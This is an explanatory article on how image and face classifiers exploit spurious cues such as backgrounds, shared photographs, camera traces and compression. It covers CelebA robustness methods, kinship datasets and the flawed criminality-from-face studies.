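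The researchers reduced each photograph to its average red, green and blue values. A logistic regression on these three numbers alone predicted the gender label with an AUC of 0.58 in COCO and 0.59 in OpenImages. They suggest this is because many of the men were on grassy sports fields, while many of the women were in close-ups and generally had lighter skin.

| What remained of each COCO photograph | AUC |
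|---|---|
| Everything | 0.93 |
| The person on a black background | 0.93 |
| The person's outline, filled in white | 0.75 |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 0.75 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 0.65 |
| A white rectangle with the person's size and location | 0.58 |
| Average red, green and blue | 0.58 |

Each row comes from a separate classifier trained on that row's kind of input, so the lower rows don't show what the classifier in the first row relied on. Removing the background barely lowered the AUC, so a gender classifier hardly needs it.

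A classifier is more likely to use the wrong cue when faces reveal the trait poorly. In the bell-curve example, a cue with an AUC of 0.58 corresponds to a difference of about 0.29 standard deviations, which is small compared with about 2.1 for an AUC of 0.93. But if the facial cue differed by only 0.5 standard deviations, the 0.58 cue would get more than half as much weight as the face.

Erasing such cues is difficult because there are so many. Meister and colleagues tried an existing method that trains a network to remove the pixels most useful for predicting gender. Of the pixels it removed, 76.8% were in the background, including objects that another classifier might need to recognise. When they instead covered the person with a rectangle, a classifier could still predict gender from the background alone, with an AUC of 0.71.

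Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar failure outside photography, in which a program Amazon developed to assess job applications favoured men. Removing applicants' names didn't help, because the program could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. Meister and colleagues recommend tracking gender during training and reporting accuracy separately for each group.

### Balancing the photographs

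A researcher can choose training photographs in which the suspected cue doesn't predict the label. In the extravert example, both groups would have the same mix of lighting. The best classifier would then give lighting a weight of zero and have an AUC of 0.64 under any lighting. This is lower than 0.87, but it comes entirely from the face.

Gender has to be balanced within each hair colour. *HSFM* (2026) points out that balancing only the two hair colours in CelebA still leaves blond men a clear minority. A researcher can make all four groups equal by keeping only as many pictures of each as there are of blond men. The balanced version described in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) has 1,387 photographs per group, or 5,548 in total, about 3% of the original training set.

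Balancing several cues at once soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no cues and a yes-or-no label make 2,048 combinations. CelebA's training pictures would average 79 per combination, but many combinations would be empty, such as bald men with blond hair.

### Training for the worst-off group

Instead of discarding photographs, a researcher can change how much each group counts. Giving the four groups equal total weight makes each blond man count about 29 times as much as an average photograph. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, goes further and minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

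minimise max over g of L_g

Here L_g is the average loss in group g. The method of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. After each batch of photographs, it raises the weights of groups with a high loss, then adjusts the network using the new weights.

These three invented rules for classifying hair show how the aims differ.

| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for blond men | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
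| Loss for each of the other three groups | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average over all photographs | 0.058 | 0.103 | 0.200 |
| Average with equal weight per group | 0.288 | 0.175 | 0.200 |
| Loss of the worst group | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Ordinary training would choose rule A, equal weighting would choose B and group DRO would choose C.

Group DRO made no difference when Sagawa and colleagues first tried it on CelebA. Accuracy in the worst group was still 41.1%, because the network had memorised the training pictures. Its training loss was close to zero in every group, so group DRO, which minimises the highest group loss, had almost nothing left to reduce.

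Group DRO worked only when the researchers prevented memorisation, either by penalising large weights in the network or by stopping training after one pass through the pictures. With the penalty, accuracy in the worst group was 37.8% under ordinary training and 86.7% under group DRO. Average accuracy was 95.8% under ordinary training and 93.5% under group DRO. A wider search for good settings raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 88.9%.

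The researcher needs to know what the shortcut is and have a label for it on every training photograph, although an approximate label may do. In one test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with the lipstick label and added four attributes that weren't the shortcut, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups instead of four. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was still 78.9%.

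Missing group labels can do more damage. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, group DRO reached 80% accuracy on blond men with complete labels but 45% with incomplete ones, about the same as ordinary training. A version designed for incomplete labels improved on the 45% result by 9%.

### When the shortcut has no labels

Several newer methods don't need gender labels on the training photographs. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network, finds the pictures it gets wrong, and trains a second network that gives those pictures more weight. If the first network relied on gender, many of its errors should be on pictures of blond men. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of an ordinary network, using a small set of photographs balanced by group.

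The first three rows of the table are results from Sagawa and colleagues, and the rest are listed in *SAGE* (2026). Validation photographs are a separate set that researchers use to choose settings, such as when to stop training.

| Method | Photographs with gender labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Validation | 47.8% | 94.9% |
| Equal weight per group | Training and validation | 83.3% | 92.9% |
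| Group DRO | Training and validation | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| DFR | Validation, also used to retrain the last layer | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| JTT | Validation | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| JTT | None | 40.6% | 88.0% |

Differences of a few points mean little because the results come from different experiments. The gap between the two JTT rows is much larger. JTT finds the difficult pictures without gender labels, but its accuracy in the worst group falls by half when the validation photographs aren't labelled by gender. Someone who doesn't suspect that the classifier is using gender has no reason to choose the settings that work for blond men.

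*Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports more success without labels for the shortcut. Its method adds a penalty to the loss when the network's outputs move far from a chosen value, which limits how much any one strong cue can dominate. Accuracy on blond men was more than double that of ordinary training.

Researchers still depend on group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) sorts methods by whether they use these labels in training or validation, and ranks those that need them only for validation. Even when a method needs none, a researcher needs group labels for the test photographs to calculate the accuracy for blond men.

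*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) uses the same hair-colour task to test models that match pictures with text, and concludes that making these models larger is not enough to reduce bias.

A good score for the worst group may also not carry over to new photographs of that group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group between training and testing, for instance by using a different mix of species in a bird-recognition task. Most existing methods lost accuracy, and one, PDE, fell by about 34.7%. This suggests that a method tuned on one sample of blond men in CelebA may do worse on blond men of other ages or with other hairstyles.

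### Editing one attribute at a time

A researcher who suspects that a classifier relies on a cue can change only that cue in a photograph. Meister and colleagues cite several studies that did this with generative adversarial networks, which are neural networks that learn to produce realistic images.

To test a gender classifier for lipstick, the researcher would add lipstick to 1,000 pictures of women who aren't wearing any and compare the scores before and after. Because each woman is compared with herself, differences in age, background and face shape cancel out. In the extravert example, raising the lighting cue by one standard deviation adds 1.5 to the score, while the same increase in the facial cue adds only 0.5. Edits like these would measure those weights directly.

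Edited pictures can also remedy the problem. If the training set shows every woman and every man both with and without lipstick, lipstick no longer predicts gender. The classifier may then use earrings or necklaces instead, which would need their own edits.

The method depends on the edit changing only one thing, but an image generator learns from photographs that have the same associations as the classifier's training set. If nearly everyone with lipstick in those photographs is a woman, the generator may also thin the eyebrows or narrow the jaw when it adds lipstick. The classifier's score would then rise partly because of these other changes. Running landmark software on the original and edited images would detect some of them, since the jaw points should not move when only the lipstick differs.

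## Face benchmarks that can be solved without the face

Editing one cue at a time works only for cues a researcher already suspects. A cruder test that takes less guesswork is to remove the face from every picture and see whether a classifier still gives the right answers. Researchers have tried this on several benchmarks, the standard photo collections they use to compare face software, and the classifier often succeeded.

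### Naming people from a patch of background

Shamir (2008), in *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools for Assessing the Performance*, cut a small rectangle from the same corner of every picture in a collection. The rectangles contained no face or hair, and many looked blank. He trained a classifier to identify the person in each picture from its rectangle.

1. For each patch, the program calculated 2,633 numbers describing its brightness, texture and edges. It took some from the original pixels and others after mathematical transformations, such as the Fourier transform, which separates fine patterns from coarse ones.
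2. It weighted each number by its Fisher score, which is high if the number differs a lot between people but little between pictures of the same person.
3. It compared a test patch with the training patches, using the weighted numbers, and gave it the name that belonged to the closest match.

Shamir trained the classifier on 80% of each person's pictures and tested it on the rest. The table shows the average accuracy over 50 random divisions of each collection.

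| Collection | People | Pictures per person | Picture size (pixels) | Patch | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORL | 40 | 10 | 92×112 | 20×20, bottom right | 2.5% | 78.8% |
| JAFFE | 10 | 22 | 256×256 | 25×200, top left | 10% | 94% |
| Indian Face Dataset, women | 22 | 11 | 160×120 | 42×80, top left | 4.5% | 73% |
| Indian Face Dataset, men | 39 | 11 | 160×120 | 42×80, top left | 2.6% | 58% |
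| Essex | 100 | 20 | 196×196 | 42×100, top left | 1% | 97% |
| Yale B | 10 | 576 | 640×480 | 100×300, top left | 10% | 99% |
| Colour FERET | 994 | 5 | 512×768 | 100×100, top left | 0.1% | 13.5% |

Two of these results have simple explanations. The makers of the Essex collection gave each person a different background because they wanted to test whether software could separate a face from its surroundings. In ORL, most of the patches included a bit of clothing. The results for JAFFE and the Indian Face Dataset are more surprising, because their patches look like the same plain background for everyone. Yale B has recognisable objects behind the faces, but they seem to be the same for all ten people.

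Accuracy was lowest on colour FERET, at 13.5%, but FERET also has by far the most people. The classifier named about 134 of the 994 people correctly, while guessing would get about one right. When Shamir used only the first ten people, accuracy rose to about 61%. That is still well below the accuracy on JAFFE and Yale B, which also have ten people each. However, the classifier had only four training pictures per person in FERET, compared with about 460 in Yale B.

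### How a blank wall can identify someone

If a photographer takes all of one person's pictures in a single session, those pictures share the same light, exposure, focus and camera position. If the next person sits down an hour later, after the sun has moved or someone has nudged the lamp, the wall behind them may be slightly brighter in every picture.

A viewer would not notice the change, but a program can. Suppose random noise gives each pixel's brightness a standard deviation of 5, on a scale from 0 to 255. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels, so if their noise is independent, the random error of the average is

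5 / √10,000 = 0.05

A difference of one brightness level between two sessions is invisible, but it is 20 times as large as this error.

Sensor noise can identify people only if different people were photographed with different cameras, since one camera would leave the same pattern in everyone's pictures. Automatic exposure could connect the wall to the person more directly, because the camera lets in more light when someone wears a black jacket, which makes the wall brighter. Shamir's experiment doesn't show which of these differences the classifier used, and the answer may vary between collections.

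His random splits made all of them useful, because pictures from one session could end up in both the training and test sets. He suggested taking each picture of a person on a different day, as Kanade had done in 1973.

### What the patches imply about recognition methods

A high score on one of these collections doesn't prove that a method recognises faces, because a program that never sees a face can also score highly. However, the patches don't show that any published method relied on the background. Many methods crop the image to the face, which removes the wall but not changes in light or exposure, because those also affect the face's pixels. Shamir therefore argued that cropping alone was not enough to make a test fair.

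He proposed correcting a method's score by subtracting whatever the background achieves beyond guessing:

P = C − (B − 1/N)

C is the method's accuracy on the faces, B is the accuracy on background patches of about the same size as the face, N is the number of people, and P is the corrected accuracy. With Shamir's figures for JAFFE, B is 94% and 1/N is 10%, so the formula subtracts 84 percentage points. A method with 100% accuracy would get a corrected score of 16%, even if it used only the shape of the face. The formula gives credit only for pictures that could not have been identified from the background, so it is better as a warning about a collection than as an estimate of how good a method is.

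Testing on a second collection is more informative. Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, did this with pictures of objects. In one collection of 60 animals photographed against a standard background, a classifier given only a 20-by-20-pixel patch from the corner named the animal correctly 33.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% for guessing. They then trained a classifier to tell cars from animals, using patches of the same size from the centres of pictures in four other collections. Accuracy was 62.7% to 72.6% when the training and test patches came from the same collection, but 48.4% to 52.1%, about chance, when they came from different ones.

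The classifier had therefore learned something about how each collection was made, which was useless elsewhere. A face recognition method that had learned the lighting of particular sessions should likewise fail on pictures of the same people from other sessions. If its accuracy hardly changed, the lighting in those sessions could not have been its main cue.

### Matching people whose faces are blacked out

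Internet photo collections avoid some of these problems because their pictures come from many photographers and places, but their backgrounds contain more for a viewer to recognise. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (2009), Kumar, Berg and colleagues measured how much this helps people on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which Deng and colleagues later used to examine ArcFace embeddings.

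Researchers showed online workers 6,000 pairs of pictures and asked whether both pictures in a pair showed the same person. Ten workers judged each pair, and the researchers averaged their answers. The researchers repeated the experiment with two altered versions of the pictures.

| What the workers saw | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 99.20% | 0.80% |
| The face, sometimes with parts of the hair, ears and neck | 97.53% | 2.47% |
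| Everything except the face | 94.27% | 5.73% |

Hiding the surroundings tripled the workers' error rate. Hiding the face instead raised it to about seven times the original, but the workers still judged 94% of pairs correctly. These figures probably overstate how well one person would do, since averaging ten answers cancels out many individual mistakes.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the setting helped, such as whether a picture came from a sports event or a press conference. They also note that some people appear in front of the same background twice. Hair and clothes remain visible too. If one picture shows a man in a suit and the other a woman with long hair, a worker can rule out a match without seeing either face. The experiment doesn't separate these cues. Using only pictures from different events would remove the shared backgrounds, and pairing each person with strangers of the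 same sex and similar age would make hair and clothes less helpful.

Kumar and colleagues concluded that recognition software should not use anything outside the face, because doing so could raise its score on LFW without helping in real use. They masked the background for their own software, which reached 85.29%, the best result on LFW at the time. Workers who could not see the faces did better than this. Even with the background masked, the software had some information about how the pictures were made, because the researchers gave it two quality measures based on image size and file size. These measures, together with four describing head position, improved its accuracy slightly. The quality measures may have helped the software adjust how much weight it gave to blurred pictures, or detect that two pictures came from the same source.

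### Relatives in the same photograph

Kinship verification is the task of deciding from two face pictures whether the people are close relatives, usually a parent and child. Two widely used collections, KinFaceW-I and KinFaceW-II, contain 533 and 1,000 related pairs. Both use internet pictures of public figures and their parents or children, with the faces cropped to 64 by 64 pixels. Researchers usually make unrelated pairs by randomly combining people from different families.

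A family photograph is a convenient source of related faces, but those faces share the same light, colour tint, blur and compression. Two people from different families almost always come from different photographs. The question "are these people related?" therefore has nearly the same answer as the much easier question "did these faces come from one photograph?"

Bordallo Lopez, Boutellaa and Hadid (2016), in *Comments on the “Kinship Face in the Wild” Data Sets*, reported that most of the related pairs came from the same photographs. They showed how little was needed to exploit this. Their method used the Lab colour space, which describes a colour by its lightness (L) and two numbers for its hue and strength (a and b). It averaged a and b over each face picture and calculated the distance between the averages:

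distance = √[(a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²]

Suppose a mother's picture averages (18, 24) and her son's, from the same yellowish snapshot, averages (17, 25), a distance of 1.4. A stranger photographed under a bluish lamp might average (10, 9), a distance of 17 from the mother. The method classifies the closer pair as relatives. It requires no training and doesn't use the shape of any facial feature, yet its accuracy was comparable to that of the best kinship methods. Bordallo Lopez and colleagues advised researchers to stop using both collections unless they had a compelling reason.

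Skin colour runs in families, so a small distance could also reflect a real resemblance. Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *From Same Photo*, tried to remove this ambiguity with a detector that had never been trained on relatives. They searched the internet for groups of people unlikely to be related, using 125 phrases such as "business meeting", and found 24,827 suitable photographs. These gave 914,517 pairs of faces from the same photograph. They created the opposite class by replacing one face in each pair with a face from another photograph.

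To build the detector, the researchers kept the weights of an existing face recognition network fixed and added a few layers that compared its outputs for the two faces. On new group photographs, the detector distinguished pairs of faces from the same photo from pairs from different photos with an AUC of 0.98. The recognition network's output therefore contained a good deal of information about the photograph, as Hill and colleagues found for lighting.

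Dawson and colleagues then treated every "same photo" answer as "related" and tested the detector on five kinship collections. They used the kinship labels to choose the cut-off score and, for each collection, how tightly to crop the faces, but not to train the detector. In TSKinFace, the task is to judge whether a child belongs to a given mother and father, so they took the higher of the child-mother and child-father scores.

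| Collection | "Same photo" detector | Average of published kinship methods | Best published kinship method |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinFaceW-I | 76.8% | 78.3% | 96.9% |
| KinFaceW-II | 90.2% | 82.0% | 97.1% |
| Cornell KinFace | 76.7% | 79.2% | 94.4% |
| TSKinFace | 88.6% | 85.7% | 93.4% |
| Families in the Wild | 58.6% | 67.2% | 74.9% |

Half the pairs in KinFaceW-II are related. If both faces came from the same photograph in 80% of the related pairs and in none of the unrelated pairs, a perfect "same photo" detector would classify 90% of all pairs correctly. The 90.2% is therefore about what one would expect if most related pairs shared a photograph.

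On KinFaceW-II, the detector was 94.8% accurate for mother-daughter pairs and 84.5% accurate for father-daughter pairs. Dawson and colleagues suggest that some relatives are more likely than others to appear in a photograph together, or that the gap is due to chance. If a kinship method had produced the same gap, it might be taken as evidence that daughters look more like their mothers than their fathers.

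They also considered it likely that neural networks trained for kinship mainly use the "same photo" signal. This is plausible because training favours whichever cue best separates the labels, but the detector's success doesn't prove that other methods used the same cue. The best published methods did better than the detector on all five collections, so they must have used something more, which could be family resemblance or another confounder. For example, in a random unrelated pair, the supposed child may be older than the supposed parent, or the two people may have different ancestry.

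The detector may not be a pure measure of shared photographs either. People in a school photograph are often of similar age and ancestry, but a face swapped in from another photograph may differ in both. The detector could have learned to treat shared ancestry as a sign of a shared photograph, and relatives share ancestry too. Dawson and colleagues say its training made it insensitive to many such signals, but random swaps would not remove this one. Running the detector on relatives photographed separately, and on strangers with the same ancestry, would show how much shared ancestry affects its results.

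Researchers disagree about whether the related pairs in KinFaceW-I come from shared photographs. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Facial Kinship Verification*, state that they come from different photographs and that only KinFaceW-II uses shared ones. Dawson and colleagues say only that KinFaceW-II has more shared photographs, and Bordallo Lopez, who also worked on the 2022 review, had earlier criticised both collections. If KinFaceW-I contained no shared photographs, the detector's 76.8% would need another explanation, such as ancestry.

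### What later kinship collections changed

The largest later collection, Families in the Wild, contains 30,725 face pictures of 10,676 people from 1,000 families. It has several pictures of each person from different periods of life, so researchers can pair a father's picture from one decade with his son's from another. According to the *Survey on the Analysis and Modeling of Visual Kinship* (2020), the collection's makers considered the difference between same-photo and different-photo pairs from the start.

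The "same photo" detector did much worse on Families in the Wild, at 58.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The task was also harder for other methods and for people. The best published method in Dawson and colleagues' list reached 74.9%, compared with 97.1% on KinFaceW-II. Wu and colleagues report that human volunteers averaged 57.5% when they skipped people they knew. Human accuracy on KinFaceW-II had been between 76.8% and 86.6%, depending on the relationship. Some of the drop may come from greater variation in age and picture quality, so it doesn't measure how much the shared photographs had helped. Organisers of kinship competitions used the KinFaceW collections in 2014 and 2015, and Families in the Wild from 2017.

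The newer TSKinFace collection, published in 2015, still had the problem. Its pictures came from family photographs, and the detector reached 88.6% on it. Two other collections, UBKinFace and Family 101, use a separate photograph for each relative. Such photographs are hard to find, so these collections often use celebrity families, which may not look typical.

Dawson and colleagues recommend running a "same photo" detector while building a collection of kinship images. The collection's makers can then remove pairs of relatives taken from the same photograph, or balance them with pairs of unrelated people from the same photograph, such as a bride and a guest at her wedding. With balanced pairs, a shared colour tint no longer predicts kinship.

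Whether the tint is a shortcut depends on what the software is for. One proposed use of kinship software is to find the parents of a lost child. The pictures of the child and the parents will come from different cameras and different days, so a method that relies on shared light would fail. Another proposed use is organising family photo albums, where two people who often appear in the same photograph are more likely to be related, and software could reasonably use this.

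### When the background is good evidence

Background also helps detect presentation attacks, in which someone tries to fool a recognition system with a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a paper mask. The edge of a sheet of paper or the reflection on a screen is outside the face, but it is part of the attack that the software is supposed to detect.

Most detectors nevertheless receive a tight crop of the face. In *Myope Models*, Neto, Sequeira and Cardoso (2021) tested whether this hurts detection. They trained the same kind of neural network with and without the area around the face, using videos of ten people from the ROSE-Youtu collection, which has seven types of fake. They then tested the networks on ten other people from ROSE-Youtu and on the NUAA and Replay-Attack collections.

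The table reports equal error rates, as in the fake speech tests. The basic detector learned only to separate real faces from fakes, while the multi-task detector also learned to classify the type of fake.

| Test collection | Basic, face only | Basic, with background | Multi-task, face only | Multi-task, with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE-Youtu | 1.32% | 0.73% | 1.26% | 0.24% |
| NUAA | 22.04% | 13.45% | 23.61% | 3.89% |
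| Replay-Attack | 29.43% | 12.29% | 26.13% | 13.91% |

Including the background helped in every comparison, even though it left fewer pixels for the face once the software shrank each picture to 224 by 224 pixels. The results on NUAA and Replay-Attack matter most, because a detector that had only memorised the rooms in ROSE-Youtu would gain nothing from pictures of different rooms. At least some of what the detectors learned from the surroundings therefore applied elsewhere. But error rates of 4% to 14% are still far above those on ROSE-Youtu, so the detectors had not learned a rule that works equally well everywhere.

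Neto and colleagues also made heat maps of the areas that influenced the multi-task detector. For a video replayed on a screen, the important areas included reflections. For a paper mask, they were mostly on the mask, with little in the background. The researchers took this as a sign that the detector used the background only when necessary, but they showed just one example of each main type of fake, all involving the same person.

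For a printed photograph, the heat map highlighted a pin holding up the paper. The pin and the reflection are both in the background, but a reflection is hard to avoid when someone points a camera at a glossy screen, while an attacker can hold a photograph by hand instead of pinning it up. The pin is there because of how the makers of ROSE-Youtu set up their fakes, so a detector that relied on it would be using a shortcut. Testing the detector on the same printed photographs without the pins would show how much it depended on them.

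## Classifiers said to detect criminals

The pin in ROSE-Youtu revealed one type of fake. The problem was more extensive in two studies of criminality, because all the photographs of supposed criminals came from different sources than the photographs of everyone else. A classifier could therefore succeed by recognising a picture's source.

Wu and Zhang published the earlier study in 2016 as *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*. In 2017 they added a reply to their critics, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*.

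Hashemi and Hall published the later study in a peer-reviewed journal in 2020 and retracted it the same year. In *Retraction Note* (2020), they explain that they had not sought their ethics committee's approval for a study using human biometric data. They give no other reason, so the retraction doesn't settle whether the classifier worked.

### Two collections of photographs

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, examined the design of both studies.

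| | Wu and Zhang | Hashemi and Hall |
|---|---|---|
| "Criminals" | 730 identity photographs from Chinese police and ministries | 5,000 mugshots from a NIST collection |
| "Non-criminals" | 1,126 photographs from websites | 5,000 photographs from five other face collections |
| People | Chinese men aged 18 to 55 | Men and women |
| Final picture | Face and upper neck, grey, 80×80 pixels | Face, grey, 128×128 pixels |
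| Best accuracy | 89.5% | 97% |
| Accuracy from giving everyone the same label | 60.7% | 50% |

Wu and Zhang excluded men with facial hair or scars. Police had published 330 of the criminals' photographs in notices for wanted suspects, and one city's police department supplied the other 400. Wu and Zhang stress that these were ordinary identity photographs, not mugshots. The non-criminals included waiters, taxi drivers, lawyers and professors, and about half had university degrees.

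Some of the labels are uncertain. Wu and Zhang count 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders, which adds up to 771 instead of 730. They also describe the criminals as convicted, although a wanted suspect may never have stood trial.

In Hashemi and Hall's collection, 96% of the mugshots and 75% of the other photographs show men. Calling every man a criminal and every woman a non-criminal would be right 61% of the time, so the gender difference alone can't explain the classifier's 97% accuracy.

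Hashemi and Hall counted 5,000 individuals in the mugshots, but NIST lists only 3,248 pictures of 1,573 people in that database, and Bowyer and colleagues could not explain the difference. If the 5,000 mugshots included several pictures of the same people, some of those people probably appeared in both the training and test pictures, which would make the test easier.

### What coincided with the labels

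Bowyer and colleagues list several differences that matched Hashemi and Hall's labels in every picture:

- Source: all the criminals came from the NIST collection, and all the non-criminals came from the other five.
- Subject: the criminals' pictures were photographs of printed photographs, while the others were photographs of live people.
- Camera: the same Kodak model had digitised all the mugshots, while various cameras had taken the other pictures.
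- File format: the mugshots were PNG files, which store every pixel exactly, and the others were JPG files, which discard some detail.
- Colour: the mugshots were grey from the start, and Hashemi and Hall converted the others from colour.

A classifier that detected any one of these differences perfectly would score 100%, even on held-out pictures, without learning anything about faces.

Hashemi and Hall had no mugshots labelled "non-criminal" and no pictures from the other collections labelled "criminal", so reweighting could not separate crime from source. This confounding is more severe than in the example with two cues, where lighting predicted the label well but not perfectly, or in CelebA, where a researcher can give more weight to the few pictures of blond men.

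Wu and Zhang's pictures were more alike, but all the pictures labeled criminal came from police and all those labeled non-criminal came from the web. Bowyer and colleagues argue that any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore help a classifier tell the groups apart.

### How camera and file traces survive cropping

Cropping to the face removes the background, but not traces that run through the whole picture. One such trace is sensor noise. Each pixel on a camera's sensor is slightly more or less sensitive to light than its neighbours:

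recorded brightness = true brightness × (1 + k) + random noise

The number k is fixed for each pixel. If k is 0.01 and the true brightness is 150, the pixel records 1.5 too much. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 would hide this error in one picture. Averaging 400 evenly lit pictures would reduce the random noise to 0.25 and reveal the error. Forensic analysts use these patterns to trace photographs to individual cameras. A crop retains the pattern of the pixels it contains.

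Bowyer and colleagues suggest that Hashemi and Hall's network may have learned to detect the Kodak camera in this way. The sensor pattern itself is a doubtful explanation, because shrinking a crop from 512 to 128 pixels across can blend about 16 pixels into one, averaging out much of the pattern. But a camera also sharpens and processes its pictures, which has similar effects across the whole picture.

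JPEG compression, used in JPG files, also leaves a trace. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block with 64 numbers for coarse and fine patterns, and rounds those numbers. If the rounding step is 10, a value of 37 becomes 40. Many values for fine patterns become zero. Cropping the picture to the face doesn't remove the rounding errors there, and saving the crop as a PNG file preserves them.

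Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues showed in *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) that a classifier can use these errors. They studied detectors of AI-generated images, trained on a collection of real photographs in JPEG format and generated images in PNG format. They then gave one detector real face photographs, first uncompressed and then with increasing JPEG compression.

| File | Real photographs classified as real |
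|---|---|
| PNG | 80.5% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

Compressing the photographs made the detector more accurate, because it had learned to associate compression with real pictures. This happened even though the detector shrank each picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels across. For two types of network, removing the differences in compression and image size from the training pictures raised accuracy on images from generators not used in training by more than 11 percentage points.

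Networks trained for other purposes also retain such traces. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined image embeddings from 47 networks. With embeddings from some of the networks trained to match pictures with text, a linear classifier could tell which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had undergone with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing.

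The camera's manufacturer was harder to identify. Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each picture, so that the networks could hardly recognise its subject, and tried to predict which of nine manufacturers had made the camera. Every network trained on both pictures and text was more than 20% accurate, and some were more than 30% accurate, compared with 11% for guessing.

### Mugshots against Labeled Faces in the Wild

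Bowyer and colleagues tested how easily a simple program could separate mugshots from other face pictures. They took 1,721 frontal mugshots from the NIST collection and 1,721 frontal pictures from LFW, all 128 by 128 pixels.

The program describes each picture with a histogram of oriented gradients, which records the directions in which brightness changes. It divides the picture into a 16 × 16 grid of cells and counts changes in ten directions in each cell. It then groups the cells into 15 × 15 overlapping blocks of four, which gives 15 × 15 × 4 × 10 = 9,000 numbers.

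The researchers trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups, on 60% of the pictures. It classified 95.86% of the rest correctly, making about 57 errors in 1,377 pictures. This accuracy is close to Hashemi and Hall's 97%, although the researchers didn't use a neural network.

This result alone doesn't show that the classifier ignored criminality, because the mugshots still showed people who had been arrested. Bowyer and colleagues therefore ran the same classifier on 689 frontal pictures from FERET, whose subjects they expected to include few or no convicted criminals. It labelled about 434 people (63%) as criminals. If it had detected criminality with an error rate of about 4%, it should have labelled about 29.

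The classifier did not detect criminality, but the experiment doesn't show which cue it used. Mugshots and LFW pictures differ in lighting, expression and head position as well as in how the files were made. The experiment also doesn't prove that Hashemi and Hall's network used the same cue. Running their network on a third collection would have been a direct test, and Bowyer and colleagues note that studies claiming to detect criminals do not include such a test.

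### Naming the dataset

In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested whether a computer could tell which of 12 collections an ordinary photograph came from. In this test, called "Name That Dataset", a support vector machine did significantly better than guessing. According to *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), its accuracy had not levelled off as the number of training pictures grew.

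Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with modern networks and three much larger collections of internet pictures (YFCC, CC and DataComp). They trained a network on a million pictures from each, and it identified which collection new pictures came from with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, although they could look through the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked. Even a network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers reached 72.4%.

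Liu and He suspected that compression or colour might explain this, so they retrained the network on altered pictures. Accuracy was 75.1% with strong noise, 78.1% with strong blur and 68.4% when they reduced the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network also used information beyond low-level traces, such as differences in what the pictures showed.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that the main cue is instead the original size of a picture, which leaves traces when software resizes it. They gave three trained networks computer-generated textures that showed nothing recognisable. Of 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. Of 1,000 measuring 640 by 640, a common size in CC, the networks assigned between 493 and 571 to CC.

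Resizing real pictures twice, first to 112 pixels and then to 224, reduced the networks' accuracy at identifying the source from 84–87% to 68–72%. Original size is therefore an important cue, though some of the drop may come from lost detail in the scene. The remaining accuracy is about twice chance, so content may be another cue. Which cue the networks use matters little for the criminality studies, because they can identify the source either way.

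Hashemi and Hall's pictures could carry the same trace. Their face crops were 238 to 813 pixels wide for the mugshots and 87 to 799 for the non-criminals. Resizing them all to 128 pixels shrank every mugshot to about half its width or less but enlarged the smallest pictures of non-criminals, so any picture slightly blurred by enlargement had to be of a non-criminal.

### A network that learned the camera

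In all these cases, the pictures' content could still have contributed. In *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (2020), Jackson, Bonner and colleagues designed a test that separates the camera's effect from the content's. They trained networks to tell two manufacturers' shampoo bottles apart by tiny differences in the printing of a code on the underside. They photographed both kinds of bottle with five phone models, in the same room under controlled lighting.

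The researchers then varied the training pictures but always tested on a set in which phone and manufacturer were unrelated. The table gives the accuracy of two network designs.

| Training pictures | ResNet34 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| All five phones for both manufacturers | 97.4% | 92.9% |
| The same two phones for both manufacturers | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| Two phones for one manufacturer, two others for its rival | 50.5% | 57.3% |

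When the training pictures used different phones for each manufacturer's bottles, ResNet34 labelled every iPhone and Samsung picture as the first manufacturer's and almost every Huawei and Redmi picture as the second's. It had learned to classify pictures by phone instead of by bottle, so it was right about half the time. Restricting the training pictures to two phones caused little harm as long as both phones were used for both manufacturers' bottles. The failure was therefore caused by using different phones for the two manufacturers rather than by using few phones.

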